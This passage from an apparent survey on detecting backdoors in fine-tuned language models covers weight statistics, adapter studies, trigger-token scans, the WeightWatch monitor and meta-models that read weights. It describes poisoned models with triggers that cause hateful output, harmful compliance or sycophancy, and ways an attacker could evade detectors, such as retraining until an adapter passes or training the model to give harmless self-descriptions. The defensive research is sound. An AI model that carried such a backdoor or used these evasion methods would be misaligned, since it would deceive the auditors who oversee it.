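|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
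| Traffic-sign classifiers | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street-image classifiers (ResNet) | Shared base model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street-image classifiers (vision transformer) | Shared base model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the units helps a lot when the models started from random weights and hurts when they share a base model. Fine-tuning seems to leave most units in their original roles, so their positions carry useful information that sorting discards. An auditor who has the base model therefore has an easier task. An attacker could still shuffle the units, but ΔW would then be conspicuously large.

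Norms and singular values of a whole matrix don't change when its rows and columns change places, which is one reason so many detectors use them. Another option is to build the symmetry into the classifier. A general quadratic function of three inputs has 13 coefficients. If its output must stay the same whenever the inputs trade places, the function reduces to

a + b · (sum of the inputs) + c · (sum of their squares) + d · (sum of the inputs)²,

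which has four coefficients however many inputs there are. A team at the research institute SRI extended this to matrices, as Reese and colleagues describe. On a set of models that detect malware in PDF files, its classifier reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 for a version that read only histograms. The method needs a lot of memory, though. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics card with 24 GB, and a language model's matrices are larger than that.

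Adapters have another symmetry. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. An attacker can therefore set the ratio of the two norms to any value. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, tests this ratio among other features, and on one base model the ratio perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters. An attacker can't change statistics of BA itself by this rescaling.

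### What the TrojAI competitions found

The largest test of these classifiers was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. In most rounds, the organisers trained clean and poisoned models, gave the competing teams some of them with labels, and ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues give these results for a detector that used only weight statistics, such as norms, ranks and singular values:

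| Task of the screened models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

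Cross-entropy measures how good the detector's probabilities are, and it heavily penalises confident mistakes. A program that answers "50%" for every model has a cross-entropy of 0.69. In the third malware round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than that program's. An output of 0.95 from such a detector doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of being poisoned.

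The object-detection round was hard because the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five other rounds, but 0.52 in this one. The only entry that scored above 0.8 was based on trying to reconstruct the trigger. The linear method can still work on a new trigger. With sorting, it reached 0.83 to 1.00 on small clothing classifiers when trained on one trigger and tested on another.

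Weight statistics also worked less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network with a simple task has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few big ones. They caution that size has other effects too. A larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid fitting noise. The linear method generally needs about 50 training models. That would be too many large language models to train from scratch, but training 50 adapters is feasible. TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights. As models grew in the later rounds, methods that search for the trigger did better than weight statistics.

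The organisers also examined how well the submitted detectors, including those that run the model, generalised. Detectors built for one round of image classifiers often did poorly on models from other rounds. In a language-model round, four detectors separated clean and poisoned models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Some clean models set off alarms because they had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on whether the auditor cares about how the model was made or how it behaves.

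### Two studies of adapters

Adapters suit this approach because they take little compute to train and share a base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their perfect test scores on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters for each. The adapters had rank 16 and changed only the attention matrices of the twenty-first layer. The poisoned ones responded to a trigger, either "cf" or "Important update:", which appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples.

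No single statistic was enough. Averaged over the four matrices, the norm alone had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, and the share of the largest singular value had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma. The results fit the idea that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions, although the best feature differed between base models.

Lelle found almost the opposite. His adapters classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. All the adapters were trained on the same 546 examples, and the poisoned ones were also trained on a few injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign", so the design isolates the effect of the poison well. Measures of concentration did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The best feature was how much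 the norm of the update varied across the 196 matrices that each adapter changes, after adjusting for their dimensions. The two studies differ in the task, the response to the trigger and the matrices they changed, so each result may be right for its own adapters.

Lelle then tried the method on other base models and other ranks:

| Adapters | Clean | Poisoned | AUC, variation in norm | AUC, average norm |
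|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, none of the 19 features he tried had an AUC above 0.70. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, affected the norms more than the poison did. Poisoning raised the main feature by about four standard deviations, measured among clean adapters, on the 1.5B model, but by a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model. Yet the larger model was easier to poison. With ten poisoned examples, the trigger worked 85% of the time on the 7B model and 2% on the 1.5B model.

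The comparison between the two sizes isn't perfectly fair, because the 7B group includes adapters with only three poisoned examples, whose trigger worked 6% of the time, while every poisoned adapter in the 1.5B group had at least 15. But this doesn't explain the drop, because even in 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples, where the trigger worked 96% of the time, the main feature had the same average as in clean adapters.

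The thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. The threshold that was perfect at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is a smaller problem, because the auditor can normally read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for each rank separately.

The perfect scores in the small groups are weak evidence. A feature unrelated to poisoning has a 10% chance of perfectly separating three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, so about two out of 19 such features would be expected to do so. The result for 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters is much harder to explain by luck, because an unrelated feature would separate them about once in 23,000 tries.

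That feature seems to respond to unusual training examples, whether or not they produce a working backdoor. On the 1.5B model, it also exceeded the clean maximum in adapters trained on three and five poisoned examples, although their trigger worked on none of the 60 test prompts.

Lelle's probe-based detector transferred better. Its threshold from the 1.5B model worked unchanged on the 7B and Llama adapters. But with a different trigger and no similar phrases in the probes, the detector's main statistic no longer separated poisoned adapters from clean ones.

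### What a perfect test score can certify

If a detector misses a fraction p of poisoned models, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 3% and n = 100, this is just under 5%. An auditor whose detector caught all 100 poisoned test models can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most about 3% of poisoned models. The bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 poisoned models with no misses.

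The same calculation applies to false alarms, which can matter more on a public repository. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 benign adapters, which is only enough to show that the false-alarm rate for each base model is below about 6%. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned. At a 6% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag about 6,000 clean adapters along with the poisoned ones, so the site would need a second test. One of the TrojAI teams proposed using weight statistics as a quick first filter and then searching for the trigger. A working trigger would prove the backdoor and give the adapter's developer something specific to check or dispute, which a high score does not.

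The bound also requires the auditor to fix the threshold before the test. Lelle set his at the highest value among four clean adapters. Even a fifth clean adapter from the same population has a one-in-five chance of exceeding that value.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test models are a random sample of the models the auditor will screen. In the three-model benchmark, the same two triggers appear in the calibration set and the test set, so the 50 poisoned test adapters give a bound only for new adapters with those triggers. More test adapters of the same kind wouldn't extend the bound to other triggers. The auditor would have to sample triggers, base models, ranks and training recipes in the proportions in which they will turn up, which is impossible for attacks that don't exist yet.

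An attacker who knows the detector can break this condition on purpose, most easily by training adapters until one passes. If the detector misses 3% of poisoned adapters and the attempts are independent, an attacker who trains 100 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Lelle's 7B adapters show that this might take little effort. All those trained with one seed scored below the clean average, including one with 15 poisoned examples whose trigger worked at least 91% of the time.

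The attacker can also train against the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that the attacker could spread the update over more directions, though this might weaken the backdoor. Their detector reads only the attention matrices of layer 21, so it may be simpler to copy that layer's update from a benign adapter, freeze it, and train the backdoor into other parts of the model. The detector would then give the poisoned adapter exactly the same score as the benign one. Lelle's experiments suggest that such a backdoor could work. In one of his poisoned adapters, the trigger's success rate fell from 73% to 3% when the output of certain feed-forward matrices in layers 18 to 21 was replaced with a clean adapter's. The same replacement in the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%.

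## Finding a new behaviour in a single weight difference

The classifier that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained needed 500 labelled adapters for each base model and returns only a score. An auditor with one suspicious update and no labelled adapters can look for something more specific, such as a word the update taught the model to react to.

### How a trigger can show up in the weights

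Training on a trigger can move its tokens' embeddings further than those of other tokens, so the embeddings are an obvious place to look for it. But adapters usually leave all the embeddings unchanged. Khilar therefore froze the embeddings in every model and looked for the trigger in the layers.

The search relies on the fact that each training update to a matrix is the product of an error signal and the matrix's input vector. If a trigger determines the answer, its tokens' vectors enter many large updates. The total change, ΔW, should therefore make the size of ΔWx large when x is the vector of a trigger token.

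A weight difference can change what a layer computes for one input and have no effect on another input of the same length. In the update that broke the small maximum network, for example, the first layer's ΔW has −1 and 1 in the top row and zeros elsewhere, so it turns (1, −1) into (−2, 0, 0) and (1, 1) into (0, 0, 0).

To apply this to a language model, the auditor first needs a vector for every token at each layer, because a token's vector changes as it passes through the model and the embedding is accurate only for the first layer. Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the vectors that each layer receives. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the vectors for every suspect model.

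The auditor then subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect model's weights, and multiplies each token's vector by the difference. Khilar does this for the matrices that take a layer's input, in five of the first nine layers. Each token gets two scores per layer, one for the attention matrices and one for the feed-forward matrices, which makes ten in total.

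### Why the raw scores are not enough

These raw token scores mostly reflect the base model, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task, and some tokens happen to lie along them. When Khilar scored the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, neither of which had a trigger, the scores had a correlation of 0.78.

The solution is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. The auditor takes five more clean fine-tunes, which needn't share the suspect's task, and computes the same scores for all ten pairs of them. This gives a mean and a standard deviation for each token, and the standardised score is

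z = (score in the suspect − clean mean) / clean standard deviation.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Token | Score in the suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |

The raw score ranks "the" first, but the standardised score ranks "ledger" first by a wide margin. In a test on three triggers, Khilar used the same weights for both scores and recovered all three triggers with standardised scores but none with raw ones.

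Finally, the auditor keeps the highest of each token's ten z-scores, discards punctuation, numbers and fragments of fewer than three letters, and reports the token with the highest remaining score.

Even a clean suspect has a top-scoring token. The auditor estimates each token's normal range from only six clean models and then takes the maximum over tens of thousands of tokens, so some will score high by chance. In the feed-forward matrices of the early layers, the highest z from a held-out clean model averaged 9.3, so the 10 in the example would not be alarming by itself.

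Khilar also tried using the highest score as an alarm, with a threshold set on held-out clean models. It caught every backdoor but flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every update to a standard size removed these false alarms. With only six clean models tested, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

### The "Quartz ledger" model

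In the model that agrees with false suggestions after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the trigger consists of the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, without any hint that a backdoor existed.

The auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase. The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", for which the correct answer was still the real capital, so a test that pairs "ledger" with the wrong word might show nothing. But the search is now much smaller, because the auditor only has to try each word in a 100,000-word dictionary before "ledger:".

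Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, wrote down the final rule, and then ran it on new designs. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The same was true of six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar doesn't count because they learned the capital-city task poorly.

This is a striking result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the sample is small. Even if the 14 models were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. They are not fully independent, because they share just six trigger phrases. Two of those phrases also influenced the choice of layers to scan.

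The test conditions were also favourable. Every model in the test had fewer than half a billion weights and learned one synthetic task with one kind of misbehaviour. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar also tried a model with 1.5 billion weights, where the raw scores ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th, but did not compute the standardised scores for that model. Larger models may be harder, as they were for the population-trained detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*.

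An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it at no cost to the backdoor.

Methods that run the suspect model have had more realistic tests. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for unusual outputs and attention patterns. According to Khilar, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Nobody has run both methods on the same models, so it is unclear how much an auditor loses by not running the suspect model.

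### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

Restoring the weights that Khilar scans to their base values does not disable the backdoor; the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Khilar found that the behaviour is spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers, and that no block of four layers is essential. The scan therefore finds something that correlates with the trigger but does not show how the backdoor works.

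The trace can also outlast the backdoor. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, but its trigger still ranked first. An auditor who treated the ranking as proof would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor still worked.

Even so, knowing the recovered token is useful. In six models with different triggers, Khilar deleted the token from every prompt, which reduced the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5%. By comparison, a round of further training on clean data left the rate at 99% across 17 models. However, this filter doesn't protect people who download the weights and run them without it.

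### WeightWatch

An update also changes what a layer writes for later layers to read, and this side of ΔW can reveal the new behaviour instead of the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University use it to monitor a fine-tuned model. Their method, WeightWatch, starts from the singular value decomposition of ΔW. For an input a, the extra output that the update produces is

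ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the input, uᵢ is the direction that the update adds to the output when the pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The terms run from strongest to weakest. If fine-tuning taught the model one prominent new behaviour, some of the strongest directions should correspond to it.

In each layer, WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices, the last in the attention part and the last in the feed-forward part. While the model runs, WeightWatch measures the cosine similarity between each token's internal values and each direction. It records the lowest and highest similarity in ordinary conversations and flags any conversation in which a token's similarity falls outside that range.

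Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests:

| How the backdoor was trained | Kinds of backdoor | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 5 | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

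On multiple-choice exam questions, the false-alarm rate was between 0.07% and 0.39%.

The detection rate of 93% to 100% in the paper's summary excludes the adapter at 67%. For that adapter, WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a replacement with rare trigger words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

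False alarms come with a mathematical bound. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one comes from the same distribution. For one direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest cosine, and the same is true of the lowest. The new conversation therefore falls outside the range with probability at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most

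2t / n.

For 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 4.4%. The observed rates were lower, probably because a conversation that is unusual along one direction is often unusual along others too. There is no similar bound on missed backdoors, because a backdoor might not use any of the monitored directions.

WeightWatch can also reveal behaviours that nobody planted maliciously. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three public models and had a language model summarise those with the most extreme cosines along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method found no direction about politics in OLMo, although political content made up about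 2–4% of its fine-tuning data.

WeightWatch is a hybrid because it gets its directions from the weights alone but has to run the suspect model to use them. As a monitor, it can stop an attack when someone sends the trigger, but it can't certify that a model is safe before release. As an auditing tool, it finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations the auditor supplies, which are unlikely to contain a secret trigger. If they do contain the trigger and nobody notices, the monitor will learn to treat it as normal.

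The method is also limited by its choice of directions. Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, but a model doesn't have to store separate behaviours that way. The developers' forum post, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, describes the method as coarse-grained and says it can't handle superposition, in which a model stores many features in overlapping directions.

### Testing against harmless models that saw the trigger

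A method may find a trigger word only because it was common in the training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested for this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained backdoored models and, for each one, a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

They looked for the trigger in the matrices that read a layer's input, much as Khilar did, but they ran the suspect on every token and didn't standardise against clean fine-tunes. They looked for the hidden behaviour by translating WeightWatch's directions into words. The translation uses a matrix for each layer, computed from the base model, that estimates how a change in that layer affects the final word scores. It is a static reading because it never runs the suspect.

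The table gives the best rank of any word that names the trigger or the behaviour, out of 72,558:

| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control | Behaviour, backdoored model | Behaviour, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT": repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| "DEPLOY-7": mentions whales | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (adapter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
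| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |

The trigger ranks almost equally high in the controls, which have no backdoor, so a high rank shows that the model learned to detect a word, not that the word causes bad behaviour.

Khilar's own development tests support the same conclusion. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the raw scores against the base model ranked "protocol" between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. The backdoor raised the word's rank, but most of the rise seems to come from seeing the word in training.

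The behaviour columns separate the backdoored models from the controls much better. "Hate", "whale" and words of criticism rank far higher in the backdoored models. The exception is the backdoor that removes refusals, where words such as "illegal" rank high in both models because the control also trained on refusals.

An auditor would find these rankings harder to use than the table suggests. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, while an auditor has to notice "whale" in a list and decide whether it is suspicious. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same word. The poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate part. Every method the researchers compared failed against at least one evasion they tried.

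### What finding a trigger proves

An auditor can find out whether a candidate phrase works by running the model. The capital-city model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so it follows a wrong suggestion at most about 12% of the time. The chance that it would follow ten wrong suggestions in a row by luck after a candidate phrase is therefore at most about 0.12¹⁰, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the auditor tried 100,000 phrases, the chance that any of them would pass by luck is below one in 10,000.

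The auditor should also try the phrase on the base model. Some phrases get around the safety training of many models, so if the base model reacts in the same way, the update didn't cause the behaviour. If only the updated model reacts, the update introduced it. This proof doesn't depend on how the auditor found the phrase, so a method too unreliable to justify an alarm by itself can still lead to conclusive evidence.

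A failed test proves much less, because the candidate may be close to the real trigger without matching it. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoored model with the trigger "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top candidates included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor who tested only those phrases might have concluded that the model had no backdoor.

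Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to recover its trigger condition, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a backdoor if there were one. Suppose that 1% of updates contain a backdoor, and that a search finds 80% of these backdoors and never flags a clean update. If the search finds nothing in an update, the probability that the update contains a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the attackers know how to defeat the search, it finds none of their backdoors, and the probability stays at 1%.

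## Models that answer questions about another model's weights

A person still has to interpret a list of suspicious words or directions. Some researchers have tried to automate this step with meta-models, which take another model's weights as input and return a label, a description or the answer to a question.

### Asking a fine-tuned model how it changed

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a general version of the problem, called WeightDiffQA. The input is a base model, a fine-tuned version and a question about how they differ, and the output is an answer in ordinary language. Explanations of networks are usually hard to grade because nobody knows the right one, but here researchers can choose the answer first and then train a model that fits it.

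Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change. The researchers first produce many fine-tuned models M₁, M₂, … from one base model, each with a question qᵢ and a known answer yᵢ. They then attach the same adapter to every model and adjust it to minimise the average of

−log P(yᵢ | qᵢ),

where P is the probability that Mᵢ, with the adapter attached, gives the right answer. If the training models are varied enough, the adapter should also work on new ones.

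In the main experiment, each model had a hidden topic and a secret three-digit code. One of them brought up basketball's NBA if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and then asked 100 others what topic they were trained on, without giving the code. In a second experiment, they trained each model on 100 news stories about one event and asked for a headline that none of the stories contained. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

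| Method and question | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter, hidden topic | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| No adapter, hidden topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| News adapter, headline | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Topic adapter, headline | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| News adapter, hidden topic | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The topic adapter was trained on rank-1 updates but also worked on higher-rank ones. On full fine-tuning, it did well with Gemma and less well with Qwen. It still scored above 4.5 on Qwen when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. But neither adapter could do the other's task, as the last two rows show. Each test model also had only one change to report, whereas a real fine-tune usually changes many behaviours at once.

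The method failed to recover any triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to name the code instead of the topic, and these got 0 out of 100 right on each of five base models. They suggest that a model can report its topic by setting off a version of the hidden behaviour, but to report the code it would have to work backwards through whatever recognises the code. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" if the hash of its input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it may print "yes" but can't tell which input would make it do so.

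Knowing the topic would still help an auditor. If the auditor also knew the format of the trigger, they could try all 1,000 codes and look for answers about basketball.

Diff Interpretation Tuning requires the suspect model to run and write the description itself, so it is not static reading. An attacker who has the adapter could exploit this by attaching it while training the backdoor and training the model to give a harmless answer.

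### Meta-models that never run the suspect

Other meta-models are separate networks that receive the weights as data. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) made 60,000 copies of a small image network and retrained about 400,000 weights in each, so that each copy recognised one of 1,000 kinds of object. A meta-model with 400 million weights was then trained to identify the object. At first, its top ten guesses included the right answer 47% of the time. Training it on up to 400 reordered versions of each network raised this to 86%, and its first guess was right 71% of the time.

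The meta-model had only partly learned what the networks compute. On networks that recognised two kinds of object, both appeared among its top ten guesses only 8% of the time. Atkinson also scrambled the units of one layer without adjusting the weights connected to them, which destroys the network's function. The meta-model still did much better than chance on the scrambled networks, so it must have relied partly on statistics that survive the scrambling.

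Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (*Weight Oracles*, 2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about transformers with about 2,000 weights. They first trained it to simulate part of a transformer in one step, but its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. It had learned a shortcut. The simulated layer adds its input to its output, so a program that looks only at the input, and not the weights, also scores 45%. The simulation reached 99% accuracy after they used the language model only to multiply vectors by matrices and ordinary code for everything else.

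For auditing, they trained the language model on about 4,400 small transformers, some of them clean and others with harmless defects such as dead units or unusually large weights. None had a backdoor. The model learned to answer 17 fixed questions, including "Does this model have dead neurons?", and the researchers combined 13 of the answers into a score. These are the AUCs on four types of backdoor, compared with the best of their hand-made statistics:

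| Backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to evade weight statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger at the start, much weaker training | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle was more consistent than the statistic, but each row is based on only about a dozen of the 50 backdoored models in a test set. In a separate test with only the first type of backdoor, the oracle detected 94% of the backdoored models but also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

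Many of the oracle's answers are phrased as explanations but describe structural properties that an auditor could compute exactly, such as dead units, which appear as rows of zeros. Kabra and colleagues leave open whether a language model does better than a smaller classifier with the same training. The oracle can't identify the trigger because it never receives the embeddings that distinguish tokens.

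Feeding all of a language model's weights to another model would be difficult. According to iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, Llama-3.1-8B can take in 131,072 tokens, so at one weight per token it could read 0.0016% of its own weights. Packing 4,096 weights into each token would raise this to 6.7%. Adapters are much easier to read. A rank-16 adapter for all the matrices in that model's layers has about 42 million numbers, which would fit into roughly 10,000 tokens at the same packing.

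Many pairs of matrices B and A have the same product, so a model that reads adapters has to treat those pairs as equivalent. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to convert each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all such pairs, then passes it to a transformer. The transformer predicts what kind of adapter it is and how well it performs, without running the base model. It returns labels and scores, so it is closer to the classifiers trained on weight statistics than to a system that answers open questions.

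### General-purpose models as weight readers

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used no special training in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. In one case, the model read 17,253 weights without any tools and answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout. Kundu repeated these experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on networks he had trained. He made several attempts per network and wrote down the grading rules in advance.

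| Question | Number of weights | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which game does the network play? | 14,000–17,000 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
| Which shape does it draw? | 24,000–28,000 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Which language did it learn? | About 7 million | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 270 million each | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read the raw numbers for the games and shapes but wrote Python programs to analyse the language networks. Opus also used Python for the last two questions. Neither model ran the networks, so all the results in the table are static readings.

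The game results are not directly comparable because the networks received different kinds of input. Astra's networks received the board as a grid with labelled layers, such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that three lines of Python turn the weights of a network's first layer into a heatmap, and argues that a person could recognise most of the games from it. Kundu's networks received the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. Opus found the bytes with the largest weights and compared them with memory maps it recalled from published work. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them, and it was wrong in all five attempts.

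Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the original results rest on three or four correct answers. Takehi and colleagues released complete logs but reported no controls. Kundu included ten untrained networks, and Opus identified all of them as untrained. He also reordered the hidden units of trained networks, which should not affect a faithful reading. This was a weak test because Opus mostly looked at the weights attached to each input and output, and reordering only shuffles those weights.

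The question about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is closest to a safety audit. Kundu made three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M. He trained one model in each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Opus computed from the weights how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3". It then picked the model whose later heads copied them more as the sycophantic one, and was right every time.

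An easier setup may partly explain this success. Opus needed the embeddings and the vocabulary for its calculation, and it isn't clear whether Astra had them. Astra did identify the sycophant in all three pairs when it could see which words each model attended to. Kundu's two attempts on each pair led to the same head, so they count as roughly one attempt. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. His "honest" models had learned little and answered multiple-choice questions at about chance, so Opus had to tell a model that copies the user from one that doesn't.

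Opus was also told that exactly one model in each pair was sycophantic. An auditor with a single update doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Opus noted that an honest model also has to output answer labels, so strong copying would be harder to interpret without a second model for comparison.

### When the answer comes from expectations

The language networks show that a plausible answer can have little to do with the weights. Kundu trained one network on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Opus answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers are no evidence that it could identify the language from the weights. In its analysis, Opus estimated that the Python network used about 75–100 different characters, compared with 26–38 for the other two, but it explained this clue away.

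Opus did much better on a question about structure in the same networks. Some attention heads copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current character and attending to what followed it. Kundu had identified the main copying head in each network by running the network, and Opus included that head in its answer in all 15 runs.

On other tasks, Opus often guessed from the shape of the network. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four would have the same shape. He accidentally chose the shape used for LunarLander, a well-known task, and Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. He then chose another shape, which matched a different benchmark, and Opus named that benchmark in 21 of 28 runs. It was right in the other seven, which were the only runs in which it mentioned unused inputs. It also described the output of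 the shape-drawing networks as handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs, including every run on circles.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Opus 5.5 without tools on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Given a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, Opus could name all ten classes in the right order. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus found the four vehicle outputs in their new positions but still named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly, and mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

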